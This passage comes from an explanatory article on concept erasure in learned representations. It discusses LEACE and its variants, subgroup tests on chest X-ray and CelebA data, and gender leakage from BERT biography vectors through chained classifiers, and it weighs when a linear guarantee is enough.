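Subgroups can be too small to test. In the X-ray data, a typical test fold has 640 images with a collapsed lung, fewer than the number of dimensions, so Hotelling's T² is undefined. Chen and Qin's test, applied after whitening, would detect a D of about 0.8 with 80% power. The other subgroup has about 3,200 images, but only 34 show a tube. Hotelling's test would detect a D of 1 there less than 20% of the time.

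He and colleagues also modified LEACE to equalise the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. When they fitted it on the same images they attacked, a logistic probe's AUROC was 0.502 and 0.483 within the two subgroups. With separate fitting data, the modified eraser preserved the diagnosis much better than LEACE did. A linear probe for a collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the modified version. But the strongest attackers still detected tubes within subgroups with an AUROC of 0.767, almost the same as after LEACE.

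Subgroup tests matter most when the task and the concept are strongly related. With one encoder, a logistic attacker given the other attribute had an average AUROC of 0.579 across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly associated. The average was 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

A grouping variable such as age may take too many values to test each one separately. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a classifier test for this case. The test weights one class so that both have the same age distribution, then checks whether the weighted accuracy is above 50%. It tests for any difference between the classes at a given age, so it can reject even when the class means are equal at every age.

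### Classifiers that use other classifiers' outputs

The predictions of a linear classifier with several classes can reveal a concept that no linear probe can find in the original vectors. In the four-point example, a linear classifier that predicts a vector's quadrant computes one linear score for each quadrant and chooses the highest. Each score has the same average for women and men, but choosing the highest is not a linear operation. A second linear classifier, given only the chosen quadrant, can recover gender perfectly by predicting "woman" for two quadrants and "man" for the other two.

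Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by using a linear eraser to remove gender from BERT vectors of the biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. Next, they trained two classifiers together. The first assigned each vector to a class, and the second predicted gender from that class. When the first had four to eight classes, the second recovered almost all the gender information.

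These classifiers were designed to leak information about gender, and their intermediate classes did not correspond to occupations. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish between the occupations in each of 15 pairs. The ordinary classifiers' predictions revealed much less about gender.

Leakage is easy to bound when a classifier has only two output classes. Suppose women and men are equally common and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 51% accuracy. Then any linear yes-or-no classifier outputs "yes" for women and men at rates that differ by at most 2 percentage points, because a larger gap would let its output predict gender with more than 51% accuracy. Equal class means alone do not guarantee this bound. In the example with values of −1, 0 and 9, a classifier with a threshold of −0.5 outputs "yes" for all of class A and only 10% of class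 B.

An auditor who knows how the vectors will be used can test the final predictions directly. Each prediction can be coded as a vector with a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. If the mean vectors for women and men are equal, both groups receive each prediction at the same rate. The predicted class is then independent of gender, so no second classifier can recover gender from it. A good occupation classifier will usually fail this test, because women and men are not equally common in every occupation.

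### Why a linear guarantee can still be useful

The main argument for linear guardedness is that it covers every linear predictor under every convex loss, including predictors nobody has trained. No experiment with a nonlinear attacker can offer the same coverage. Akbari and colleagues found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover concepts from the output of earlier nonlinear erasers, even those that retrained the language model. These erasers could have passed an audit that used a weaker classifier.

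Stronger erasure also tends to remove more of the information that makes a representation useful. Obliviator erases step by step partly to measure how much task performance is lost as the concept becomes harder to recover. Even perfect erasure would not solve the subgroup problem. He et al. prove that if a task and a concept are associated, vectors that are independent of the concept but still carry information about the task must reveal something about the concept once the task label is known.

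A linear guarantee is most useful when the system that uses the representation is linear. In the X-ray study, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung by 0.176 but that of a multilayer perceptron by only 0.021, so most of the information was still available to nonlinear models. This may be acceptable if a hospital controls the model and uses only a linear classifier, but not if it publishes the vectors for anyone to analyse.

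Linear erasure can also be a first step, as in two versions of *MANCE*. When nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either a nonlinear eraser or controls outside the representation, such as restricted access and data-use agreements.
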